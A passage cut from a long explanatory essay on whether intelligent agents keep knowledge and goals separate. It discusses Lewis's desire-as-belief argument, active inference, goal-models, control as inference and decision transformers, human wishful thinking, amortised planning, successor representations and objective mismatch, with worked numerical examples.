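| Before | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
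| After | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The new evidence moves 0.1 of probability between the two cases in which the town doesn't build. P(Å) rises to 0.7, while P(Å | A) stays at 0.6, so the equation fails.

*Desire, expectation, and invariance* shows that Lewis's premise about learning A conflicts with the standard formulation of the theory he was using. In a common version of that theory, any proposition that is certain has a desirability of 0, so learning A changes V(A) unless it was already 0. The paper then refutes, without Lewis's premise, every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness. Byrne and Hájek argue in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that an opponent of Hume can escape Lewis's result by adopting a form of causal decision theory, or by saying that the result applies only to impossibly ideal reasoners.

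Hájek and Pettit's own solution is to let the proposition Å depend on the agent's state of mind. When the agent learns the evidence about the bridge, "good" may pick out a different proposition, whose probability still matches V(A). Lewis had foreseen this and thought the victory too easy, since a proposition chosen afresh for each state of mind need not have anything to do with objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that some respectable ethical theories do make goodness relative in this way. They also note a problem. If the equation holds for one pair of probability and value functions, Bolker's transformation gives other pairs that represent the same agent equally well but for which the equation fails. The match would then depend partly on the choice of scale, just as water freezes at 0 degrees only on the Celsius scale.

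Lewis's result supports keeping beliefs and desires distinct in the theory of an ideal agent, at least against the simple equation. It does not show that a brain or a program stores them in different places, or rule out a closer relation between them. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person wants things in proportion to their *expected* goodness, and argued that both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept this. If someone thinks a concert is equally likely to have a goodness of 10 or 2, their desire to go should have a strength of 6. Broome's proposal is consistent with decision theory. An agent built on it could hold everything specific about its goals in its beliefs about what is good, and would need only a general tendency to pursue whatever had high expected goodness.

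## The case for treating goals as a kind of prediction

Broome tied desires to beliefs about goodness, while a theory from neuroscience treats goals as predictions of what the agent will observe. On this view, a person who steps out into the cold always predicts that their body temperature will be about 37°C, and puts on a coat to make that prediction come true. The same mathematics could then describe both knowledge and goals, and perhaps one component could handle both.

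### Active inference

The theory that treats goals as a kind of prediction is called *active inference*, and its best-known advocate is the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Lionel Levine (2026) compares it with expected utility theory in *Math for AI Safety*. The agent has a *goal distribution* g, which assigns a higher probability to each possible observation x the more the agent wants it. The *surprise* of an observation is −log g(x), and the agent tries to keep surprise low.

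This covers any bounded utility function over observations. To convert one, take the exponential of each utility and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

g(x) = exp(U(x)) / Z, so log g(x) = U(x) − log Z

Since Z is the same for every observation, it doesn't affect any choice. In the original drug example, a cure was worth 100, relief 40 and no change 0. Dividing these by 50 keeps the exponentials small.

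| Result | U | exp(U) | g | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 2 | 7.39 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Relief | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.21 | 1.56 |
| No change | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 2.36 |

Drug B is equally likely to bring a cure or no change, so its expected surprise is 1.36. Drug A brings relief nine times in ten, and its expected surprise is 1.64. The doctor gives B, as before, because its expected surprise is lower.

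The 0.70 for a cure expresses a preference rather than a forecast. Drug B still cures half of patients, and the doctor needs that figure to calculate the expected surprise. An active inference agent therefore has two sets of probabilities, one for predicted outcomes and one for preferred outcomes. Engineers can replace the preferences without changing the predictions, so this design passes the replacement test.

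Perception and action then become two ways of reducing a mismatch. When an observation x arrives, the agent looks for a belief q about the hidden state z of the world that makes the *free energy* small:

F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − log p(x)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the agent's belief, q, is from the exact answer given by Bayes' rule, and it is zero when they match. The exact answer is often too hard to compute, so the agent picks the best q from a family of simple ones. The agent revises this belief to fit the world through perception, and it acts to make the world fit its goal.

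To choose a policy π, the agent minimises the *expected free energy*:

G(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

Minimising the first term alone is the same as maximising expected utility. In the second term, I is the amount of information the agent expects each observation to give about the hidden state. An expected-utility maximiser values information only if it could improve a later choice, but an active inference agent also values it for its own sake. A doctor who followed this formula might order a test whose result couldn't change the treatment. The second term also makes the scale of the utilities matter. If the doctor had divided them by 500 instead of 50, information would count for ten times as much relative to curing the patient.

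A well-known objection is that an agent that avoids surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. It would do so if it measured surprise against its own forecasts. But if it measures surprise against a goal distribution g that favours food, an empty room is surprising however accurately the agent predicted that it would be empty. This answer works only because g differs from the forecast.

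Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, tested the approach on four control problems, such as swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there. The agent started with no data and learned its world model as it acted. The researchers gave it the goal as a formula, so it only had to learn what its actions did. Rewards were constant except near the goal, which made exploration important.

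By the tenth attempt, the agent kept the pendulum upright 75% of the time, compared with 27% for the best rival, a planner with an exploration bonus tuned for the task. On a similar task with a pole on a cart, the scores were 89% and 42%. Without the information terms, the agent never reached the goal in its tenth attempt on three of the four problems, although random actions sometimes did. When the goal was beyond the planning horizon, every plan scored equally badly and the agent stayed near its starting point. The full agent did little better than random actions at driving an underpowered car up a hill (38% against 32%).

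These results are good evidence for rewarding information, at least on small tasks. They are much weaker evidence for writing goals as probabilities, because a designer could add the same information bonus to an ordinary reward. Someone also still has to choose g, and Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) point out in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to do this.

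### Ngo's goal-models

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo takes the idea further by proposing to describe the goals of intelligent agents with *goal-models* instead of utility functions, which score each state of the world but don't describe a target. A goal-model is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. We can therefore ask how far the agent's picture of the world is from the world it wants, and whether an action would bring the two closer.

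Ngo's main argument is that utility functions are "global but shallow", while goal-models are "local but deep". A utility function has to score every possible world, so the usual examples depend on simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. An architect with a cathedral in mind knows in detail how its parts should fit together, but may have no idea how to score a different cathedral, or what chance of building one would be worth a given chance of building another. Similarly, a rocket locked on to a target keeps checking and correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss on the left.

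This works well for agents that can steer gradually towards their goal, but less well for those that have to make a risky choice. The doctor with two drugs needs to know how much worse relief is than a cure, which a detailed picture of a healthy patient doesn't show. Ngo accepts that a student who hopes to run a big company must first compare plans by their chances of success. He suggests that the standards for such comparisons come from another steering process, in which people try to keep their lives consistent with an identity such as "I'm a good person". When a reader asked where identities come from, someone replied that they came from whatever the brain had rewarded in the past, which sounds a lot like a reward function.

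Another reader thought that goal-models could help with ontological crises. If a goal-model records why each part of a goal matters, which a bare list of utilities doesn't, an agent might be able to repair the goal after discovering that one of the parts doesn't exist.

Ngo calls the proposal inchoate and says he doesn't know exactly what a world model is. He also thinks both kinds of model predict observations and actions, and differ mainly in emphasis. A difference in emphasis can't be quite enough, because the agent has to know which model to correct when the two disagree. If a doctor's world model contains a sick patient and the goal-model contains a healthy one, the doctor should treat the patient, not conclude that the patient is well. The agent therefore still needs something that marks one model as knowledge and the other as a goal.

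### Conditioning on success

*Control as inference* puts the goal and the forecast into one probability model. An agent using this method assumes that things went well and infers which action probably came before that outcome, rather than searching for the action with the best results.

Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the method. Each step of a Markov decision process gets an extra yes-or-no variable, Oₜ, which means roughly "this step was optimal". Its probability is exp(r), where r is the reward for that step, after subtracting a constant so that no reward is above zero. A *trajectory* τ is a complete sequence of states and actions. If every Oₜ is "yes", then by Bayes' rule

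P(τ | success) ∝ P(τ) · exp(total reward of τ)

The agent can use this distribution to calculate the probability of each first action, and act accordingly. When each action has only one possible result, the most probable trajectory is the feasible one with the highest reward, so finding it is ordinary planning.

Treating goals as a kind of prediction is attractive because every general technique for calculating probabilities can then be used for planning. Rawat adds that the same model can be run in reverse to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

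*Decision transformers*, introduced in 2021, apply a related idea to recorded behaviour. They use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

1. Developers collect records of agents doing a task, whether well or badly. At each step they note the return, meaning the total reward from that point to the end.
2. They train the network to predict the next action from the earlier states and actions and the return that followed.
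3. To use it, they enter a high return, and the network predicts the action that would come next in a record with that return.

A decision transformer predicts what a successful agent would do, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts with asking for the value of an action. It has no utility function and doesn't compare the values of actions. Acting on this kind of prediction is another way to turn a predictor without goals, such as LawZero's, into an agent.

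### The gamble

Conditioning on success goes wrong when success can come from luck. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 10, while a gamble gives 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is 5, so the safe action is twice as good. Now suppose a developer has records of 500 safe actions and 500 gambles, and the gambles succeeded at the expected rate, 25 times.

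| Action | Result | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 500 |
| Gamble | 100 | 25 |
| Gamble | 0 | 475 |

The developer wants the best result and asks for a return of 100. Only 25 records have that return, and the agent gambled in all of them, so a perfectly trained network gambles every time and receives 5 on average. More data wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

Asking for 10 would give the right action, but to choose 10, the developer must already know that the gamble rarely succeeds. The world model should have supplied that kind of knowledge.

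Conditioning also changes what the model predicts about the gamble. Only 25 of the 500 gambles (5%) paid off, but every gamble in the records with a return of 100 did. An agent that assumes success therefore expects to win whenever it gambles.

Control as inference has the same problem in a milder form. In general, conditioning changes the transition function to

P(s′ | s, a, success) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · P(success from s′ onwards)

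The second factor depends on the rewards, so the goal affects the world model. The size of the effect depends on the *temperature* α, which divides every reward before the exponential is taken. When α is 100 and the prize is 100, the agent predicts a 12.5% chance of winning the gamble. Raising the prize to 300 raises that prediction to 51%, although the actual odds are the same. The replacement test therefore fails, because changing the utility function changed the predictions.

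Sergey Levine describes such an agent as assuming it has some control over luck. At a temperature of 10, it would value the gamble at about 70, because one very good outcome dominates the calculation even when most outcomes are bad.

### Holding the transition function fixed

Levine's repair is to let the agent adjust its policy but not the world. It still looks for a distribution over trajectories close to the one that conditioning gives, but every candidate has to use the true transition function. With α as the temperature, the agent then maximises

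E[total reward] + α · (entropy of the policy)

Entropy measures how random the policy is, so the second term keeps the agent trying different actions. An action's value becomes its reward plus the ordinary average value of the next state, as in Bellman's equation, and the gamble is worth 5 again.

| Temperature α | Gambles after conditioning | Predicted chance of a win | Gambles after the repair | Predicted chance of a win |
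|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.6% | 12.5% | 48.8% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 37.8% | 5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.7% | 5% |

As the temperature falls, rewards matter more relative to randomness. The conditioned agent then gambles every time, and the repaired agent almost always takes the safe 10. If the prize rose to 300, the gamble would be worth 15 on average and the repaired agent would prefer it, while still expecting to win 5% of the time.

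The repair thus restores the separation between knowledge and goals. The agent's forecasts of how the world will respond to each action no longer depend on its goal. Its forecasts of its own later actions still do, as they should, because it will choose those actions to pursue the goal.

The drawback is that the agent no longer just conditions on success. Levine finds this "a bit unsatisfying", because the appeal of the original method was that planning needed only ordinary probability. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by comparing several standard kinds of probabilistic inference. It showed that planning in a world with randomness does not match any of them exactly. The older methods are adequate only where chance plays a small part.

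Other recent work also averages over chance outcomes before introducing the goal. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) assigns probabilities to whole policies according to their expected returns, so "always gamble" would be worth 5. Nuijten and de Vries also hold their transition function fixed, for the same reason as Levine. The related *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) replaces the reward function with a preference distribution over future states, and its planning produces a distribution over action sequences.

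Some designers deliberately make a world model optimistic. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes a training method that raises the predicted probability of transitions that turned out better than expected, which encourages the agent to explore when rewards are rare. The designers can control the strength of this bias, but if someone reused the model for another goal, its predictions would still be biased toward outcomes that were good for the old one.

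### Experiments with random environments

Most early tests of decision transformers used tasks with little or no randomness, which hid the problem. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built three tasks in which luck matters. In the first, the agent could take a guaranteed reward of 1 or one of two gambles. The second was Connect Four against an opponent with a 20% chance of failing to defend the rightmost column. The third was a simplified form of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random.

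They compared a decision transformer with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action, and with their own fix, ESPER. ESPER groups the recorded trajectories so that knowing a trajectory's group doesn't help predict how chance events will turn out, then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average. In the example above, the safe choices would average 10 and the gambles 5, so asking for the highest number available would produce the safe action. The best possible score on every task was at most 1.

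| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages over only three training runs, on tasks that Paster and colleagues designed to expose the fault. But the fault doesn't depend on those details. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 250,000 steps to 5 million did not improve the decision transformer. Paster and colleagues also proved that, even with unlimited data, an agent of this kind can reliably achieve a requested result only if conditioning on that result leaves its world model, the transitions it predicts, unchanged.

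In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found that the habits of whoever produced the data can cause a second error. Suppose one slot machine pays out 90% of the time and another 10%, but the records contain 100 plays of the good machine and 900 of the bad one. Each machine then has about 90 wins in the records. An agent that imitates the winning plays will choose each machine half the time and win 50% of its plays, when it could have won 90% by always choosing the good machine.

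Their solution lets the agent condition on a summary of the future, but trains the summary to leave out anything the agent couldn't have known from its history and its latest action. It came close to the best possible score on the slot machines. On a frozen lake where the agent sometimes slips sideways, it did about as well as a decision transformer when the data came from a fairly skilled player, and outperformed it as the data got worse.

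How much the gambling error matters depends on how predictable the task is. Štrupl and Szehr (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, proved that methods of this kind are near-optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. The error would not affect a chess program that knew its opponent's replies, but it could affect a doctor, who can't be sure how a patient will respond to treatment.

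Some problems remain even without the randomness. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) lists a failure to "stitch" trajectories. If one record shows a good route from A to B and another shows a good route from B to C, a planner with a world model can join them, but a decision transformer may not. A commenter on Ngo's essay raised another problem. The predicted action depends on how the agents in the data usually continued, so a brilliant chess sacrifice may look like a poor move if most players who tried it later made a mistake.

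### Wishful thinking in people

If human brains treated goals as predictions the way a conditioned model does, people would overestimate the chances of outcomes they want. They sometimes do, but the evidence only roughly matches the theory.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with a total of 1,714 participants. Participants saw a pattern and earned a bonus for correctly identifying which of two types it was. In the first experiment, one type brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds, and the other brought no shock. Participants' answers didn't affect whether they were shocked, so they had every reason to be accurate. In three further experiments, the threat was a loss of money. The researchers kept switching which type was threatening so that the threatening patterns would be no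 harder or easier to recognise overall than the safe ones.

They measured wishful thinking as the percentage of harmless patterns that participants identified correctly minus the percentage of threatening ones. In all four experiments, participants were significantly worse at recognising the threatening patterns, and the gap was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the first three, raising the bonus by a factor of up to 200 did not reduce the gap. In the fourth, participants could look for as long as they liked, and higher bonuses reduced wishful thinking, but only among those who looked more carefully and became more accurate.

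The fifth experiment, with 600 participants, compared losses with gains. Wishful thinking appeared again for losses but not for gains, where participants were somewhat pessimistic. This fits poorly with the idea that the brain conditions on success. A model that multiplies each probability by the exponential of its utility would be biased equally by a possible gain and an equal loss, and more by a bigger loss. Engelmann and colleagues found that bigger losses made people more anxious but had no significant effect on their wishful thinking. Anxiety seems to explain these results better than a general merging of goals with predictions.

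Earlier results were mixed, perhaps because most laboratory studies had used gains. Engelmann and colleagues cite one study that found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and another whose positive result did not replicate. A 2007 meta-analysis found that people's wishes affected which outcome they predicted, but not how probable they said it was. Outside the laboratory, football fans remained optimistic about their own team even when offered up to $50 for accuracy.

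The AI company Conjecture took a stronger view in *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023). It argued that psychologists should stop treating biases as noise added to a clean system of beliefs and values, because beliefs and values are entangled from the start. In its example, a person hears criticism of an idea for a new tool. Their judgement of whether the tool would work is mixed up with liking the idea, and separating the two takes deliberate effort. Conjecture offered no experiments, and the results of Engelmann and colleagues fit a weaker claim, since their participants still identified many threatening patterns correctly and clearer evidence reduced the bias.

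In March 2026, a writer on an online forum advised people to imagine the future as neutrally as they can and to let their wishes affect only what they do now. This is roughly Levine's repair applied to daily life. The writer was fairly confident that it helps, but based this on personal observation of many people, the writer included, and not on a study.

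## The case that learning merges the parts because merging is cheaper

Even if knowledge and goals are different things, a trained system may not store them separately, because separation takes more computation. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who worked at Conjecture, made this argument in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). He starts with an agent whose world model, planner and reward function are interchangeable parts. Such an agent can take on a new goal at any moment, but it has to plan afresh at every step, which is slow. Designers therefore often train a policy or a value function, which gives an answer almost immediately. Training does the planning in advance for one reward function, so the resulting policy may be very bad for another.

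### Paying once or at every decision

Millidge's earlier essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, compares two ways of using computation to choose actions. A *direct* optimiser works out the best action when it meets a situation. For example, a chess program that searches from the current position needs only the rules and a great deal of computation per move. An *amortised* optimiser learns a mapping from situations to good actions, so it uses a lot of computation during training and little afterwards. It may need millions of games to learn chess. With unlimited computing power, the direct optimiser would find the best move, while the amortised one would only match the solutions in its training data more closely. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combines the two methods, as AlphaZero does.

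Merging can affect what a network knows as well as how it plans. If rewards alone train a network, the training doesn't push it to learn facts that don't affect those rewards. A robot that earns points for clearing a table quickly, and loses none for breakages, may never learn which cups are fragile. Changing its rewards would then not be enough to give it the goal of protecting those cups, because it wouldn't know which ones they are.

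Several readers objected to Millidge's title because the orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, and he doesn't dispute it. He claims that one running system can't easily switch between arbitrary goals. He agreed that this ability needed another name and suggested "well factoredness". Another reader pointed out that models trained on very broad data can already pursue most goals that people in the data might plausibly have, so a system can be fairly flexible without being able to pursue every goal.

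In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) measured how much computation planning takes in LeWorldModel, a small world model of the kind LeCun favours. Its standard planner samples 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, and each new round samples around the best sequences from the last. Each sequence has five steps, so a single plan takes 45,000 predictions. They replaced this planner with a small network that takes the current features, the features of a goal image and the number of steps left, and returns the next action.

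The network made decisions 100 to 130 times faster than the planner and did at least as well in seven of eight comparisons. It succeeded in 98.7% of trials at moving a cube, compared with 67.0% for the planner. Training took about 20 minutes for each environment. In a two-room navigation task, the network saved about 10 seconds per episode, so it would make up for its training time after roughly 120 episodes.

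This is good evidence that planning in advance takes less computation, but training merged only the predictions and the search. The goal picture is still a separate input. The network would be less flexible than the planner with a different kind of goal. To make the robot avoid a hot pan, an engineer could add a penalty to the planner's score, but the network has no input for penalties and would need new training.

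Planning is also getting faster. In *Fast-JEPA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to propose a first plan and searched only near that plan. Their world model predicts the end result of a whole action sequence directly, rather than each state in turn. Over four tasks, a plan took 10.88 milliseconds, about one 67th of the time LeWorldModel's planner took on the same hardware, and the success rate was 96.5%, compared with 82.4% for LeWorldModel. Like AlphaGo, this system is a hybrid, but it still compares predicted results with a goal before it acts. Millidge describes a trade-off curve between flexibility and computation, with different designs at different points. Results like these move the curve, so an argument based on computation can't permanently settle how much merging to expect.

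### The successor representation

The successor representation is one of the intermediate points on that curve. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, define it as a table M. The entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits to state s′ that the agent expects if it starts in s and follows its usual policy, where a visit t steps away counts as γᵗ. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies each entry in that state's row by the reward r(s′) and adds up the results:

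V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) · r(s′)

*Reward Bases*, a paper on how brains might handle several types of reward, gives a short derivation. If T contains the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy, then

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

The first term is the reward now, the second is the discounted reward one step later, and so on. Everything inside the brackets describes where the agent will go, and only r specifies the reward it gets there.

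Suppose an agent always walks from room 1 to room 2 to room 3 and then stops, and γ is 0.5. From room 1, the discounted visits to the three rooms are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A reward of 8 in room 3 makes room 1 worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the reward moves to room 2, room 1 is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4. Once the agent knows where the reward is, it can calculate this without walking the route again.

After other kinds of change, M gives the wrong values. Suppose the reward stays in room 3 but somebody locks the door between rooms 2 and 3. The agent discovers this after being placed in room 2, and it corrects the row of M for room 2. The row for room 1 still contains 0.25 visits to room 3, because the agent updates a row only when it leaves that room. Or suppose the door stays unlocked, but room 2 has a side door to a closet, which the agent has always ignored because the closet was empty. If a reward of 100 appears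 in the closet, the best plan from room 1 is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25. But M contains no visits to the closet, so the agent calculates the closet's contribution as 0 × 100 = 0.

| What the agent learns, without going back to room 1 | Correct value of room 1 | Model-free | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 8 moves from room 3 to room 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Door to room 3 is locked | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
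| 100 appears in the closet | 25 | 2 | 2 | 25 |

The closet also shows that M is not a pure world model. M is separate from the current rewards, but it predicts where the agent will go based on the agent's usual behavior, which comes from its old goals.

In return, the agent needs only one multiplication and one addition per state to evaluate its position, instead of searching through possible futures. But it must store M in memory, with an entry for every pair of states, or a million entries for 1,000 states. Russek and colleagues also describe two ways to keep M current. The agent can store a one-step model and recompute M from it before each decision, or it can correct outdated rows by replaying past experiences while it rests. Both methods bring back some of the computation that M was meant to save, although replay does it when nothing urgent is happening.

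### Habits and planning in animals and people

If merging knowledge with goals saves computation, brains should do it too, especially in familiar or hurried situations. Researchers usually test this by spoiling a reward that an animal has learned to work for, as in the mouse experiment.

*Stimulus control of habits* describes a version with rats, which learned to press particular levers for sucrose pellets. The researchers then gave some of the rats lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, after the pellets, and those rats came to eat far fewer. In a test without pellets, they still pressed as much as rats that had received harmless salt. They had learned that the pellets were bad but, like a model-free agent, they didn't press less until pressing produced pellets again.

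Other rats do adjust at once when a reward is devalued, and brain damage can change whether a rat adjusts. Russek and colleagues summarise experiments on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Rats with damage to its dorsomedial part stop adjusting to devalued rewards, while rats with damage to its dorsolateral part keep adjusting even after extensive training. This suggests two partly separate systems. But both parts receive similar signals from dopamine neurons, which is odd if one plans and the other only stores values. Russek and colleagues propose that both may learn in the same way from different inputs, one using the present state and the other using the states expected to follow it.

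Habits are harder to induce in people than in animals. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews an influential experiment in which participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Participants with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits through extra training. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of repetition and notes that even the animal result doesn't always replicate.

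Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of the participants who seemed to act from habit still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training made no difference, and most students stopped pursuing the outcome that cost them money. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

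These failures count against the simple prediction that practice merges knowledge with goals, at least over three days in a laboratory. The effect of time pressure fits better with the argument that merging saves computation. In experiments that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite, people gave habitual responses when they had to respond very fast, but followed their current goals when they had longer to prepare. They apparently had a stored response and could also work out a better one, but used the stored one when they didn't have time to.

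A second type of experiment, the *two-step task*, tests whether people plan when making ordinary choices. In the usual version, a person first picks left or right. Each option leads to its own screen 70% of the time and to the other option's screen 30% of the time, and a second choice on that screen may win money. Suppose a person picks left, lands on the screen that usually follows right, and wins. A model-free learner will tend to pick left again because left came before the win, while a model-based learner will tend to pick right because right leads to the winning screen more often. People do some of both. According to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, they rely almost entirely on stored responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted.

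The two-step task can't distinguish full planning from the successor representation, because only the rewards change and the routes stay the same. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues therefore changed the rewards in some rounds and the routes in others (*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, 2026). They tested 520 people, half of them heavy drinkers, in a virtual bar or apartment. Participants first learned the best of four paths through ten states. They then started from the middle, where they could discover a new reward or changed connections. Finally, they went back to the beginning and chose again.

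The clearest results come from the 130 light drinkers who searched the apartment for hidden cash. They often switched to the new best path after a reward changed, but after the connections changed, they switched no more often than in a control round with no relevant change. A full planner should cope with both changes and a model-free learner with neither, so neither strategy alone explains the pattern.

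The standard successor representation doesn't explain it either. One round was like the closet example, with a large reward in a place that participants had learned to avoid, and they handled it as well as any other new reward. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may store the visits they would expect if they wandered at random. In the example above, a random walker would enter room 3 half the time and the closet the other half, so the row for room 1 would be 1, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. With 8 in room 3 and 100 in the closet, room 1 would be worth 13.5, which includes the new reward. Old goals also affect a table like this less than one based on habitual behaviour.

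Musial and colleagues thought of the random-wandering account after seeing the data. A planner that learns about rewards faster than about connections would make much the same choices, but the random-wandering account fitted them slightly better, especially with some model-free learning added. It also fitted the response times. People answered faster after a change of connections (529 milliseconds) than after a change of reward (576 milliseconds), although a planner should have had at least as much to work out after a change of connections. Heavy and light drinkers did not differ in their use of the random-wandering strategy, but in the virtual bar both groups seemed to use it less and rely more on model-free learning.

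Pure successor representations probably don't explain everything animals do. Russek and colleagues point to early experiments in which rats took a sensible detour when their usual route was blocked. Overall, the evidence suggests that brains merge the parts to different degrees and can separate them when it matters, though this takes time.

### Objective mismatch

Planning takes computation, which is a reason to merge the planner with the goal. Limited capacity is a separate reason to let the goal influence the world model.

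Suppose a kitchen camera produces 10,000 pixels, and the cup that a robot has to move fills 50 of them. One model predicts the background perfectly but gets the cup completely wrong, so it predicts 99.5% of the pixels correctly. Another predicts the cup perfectly but gets 5% of the background wrong, so its accuracy is about 95%. Training for overall accuracy favours the first model, even though the robot needs the second. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses background pixels and small moving objects as its example of *objective mismatch*, the difference between what a model is trained for and what an agent uses it for. A model with unlimited capacity could predict both the cup and the background, but a real model has limited capacity and has to predict some things less accurately.

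Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether more accurate models lead to better control. They collected 1,000 learned models of Cart Pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward a planner earned using it. Accuracy and reward tended to rise together when accuracy was measured on data from expert performance, but showed no clear trend when it was measured on data covering the whole range of possible states.

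They then used an algorithm to damage a good Cart Pole model on purpose. It adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1% of the parameters, to make the planner do badly without making the model's predictions worse. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy on its test data slightly improved. The altered model misled the planner at one critical moment, and so brief an error hardly affects average accuracy. Because the algorithm searched for this failure, the experiment shows that an accurate model can still lead to bad plans, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that later research has often found little correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the actions chosen with it.

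Most remedies use the goal to shape the model. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples close to the best path for the task. This improved control with small datasets, but it required knowing the best path in advance. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward, so that any improvement to either raises the bound. MuZero's value-equivalent model is another example. All of these models are better for their own task because they devote less capacity to everything else. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a model fitted closely to what the agent currently does is often acceptable for a single task, but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

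Planning sometimes fails for reasons other than a poor world model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of LeWorldModel on two-room navigation. The version with the best one-step predictions reached 12% of distant goals, while the one with the worst reached 54%. Three versions is a small sample, and they also differed in how much of the past they took into account. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) followed up the same experiments, in which planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. It concluded that the model already encoded the information needed to close the gap, but the planner's way of scoring results couldn't use it. An engineer could fix that by changing the score without changing the world model, as separation is supposed to allow.

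### Values too large to hand over

In *The AI is the model*, Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, says he once hoped to extract human values as a separate object, something like a utility function, and plug it into an AI that would do the planning. He came to think the object would be too big to build or use.

Steiner's example is wanting to go to the gym. If an AI models the world as atoms, its model has no object called "the gym". To represent the desire, it needs a model of Steiner as a person who wants things, along with the concepts he thinks in, such as "go" and "gym", each of which depends on other concepts. People also care about how things change and how long they last, so the utility function would have to score whole histories of the world, not just single states.

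Nobody could write out such a function in full, so a usable version would be compressed and expressed in human concepts, and the planner would have to use it repeatedly. If developers then trained the whole system together, each part would adapt to the others, "like two trees growing intertwined". Steiner adds that people's opinions about ethics might rightly change how the AI interprets their values, or even how it makes decisions, in which case the goals would partly describe the AI itself.

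The number of possible outcomes doesn't by itself prevent separation. The scoring rule for chess takes only a few lines, yet a program can apply it to any of an astronomical number of positions. A planner could likewise use a separate module to judge each outcome as it arises. Steiner's argument is stronger as a point about what that module would have to contain. Judging whether a patient is better off, for example, takes a lot of knowledge about patients. Either the module has its own copy of that knowledge, which takes extra resources and can conflict with the world model, or it uses the world model's concepts and risks an ontological crisis when they change.

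### Agents given new rewards after training

Millidge's argument is about agents with one task or a small range of similar ones, and he calls merging a good trade for them. An agent with many different tasks can spread the cost of a reusable world model over all of them, and Zhu recommends one for generalist agents. (The behaviour of an agent that is good at enough different goals even determines a model of its environment.)

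Researchers have recently built agents that can be given a goal after training and still make decisions quickly. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes *behavioral foundation models*, which train on reward-free records of an environment. A user then supplies a reward function, and the model produces a roughly optimal policy for it without further learning or planning.

Many of them extend the successor representation by storing predictions for many policies instead of one. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the best value for a reward function r as

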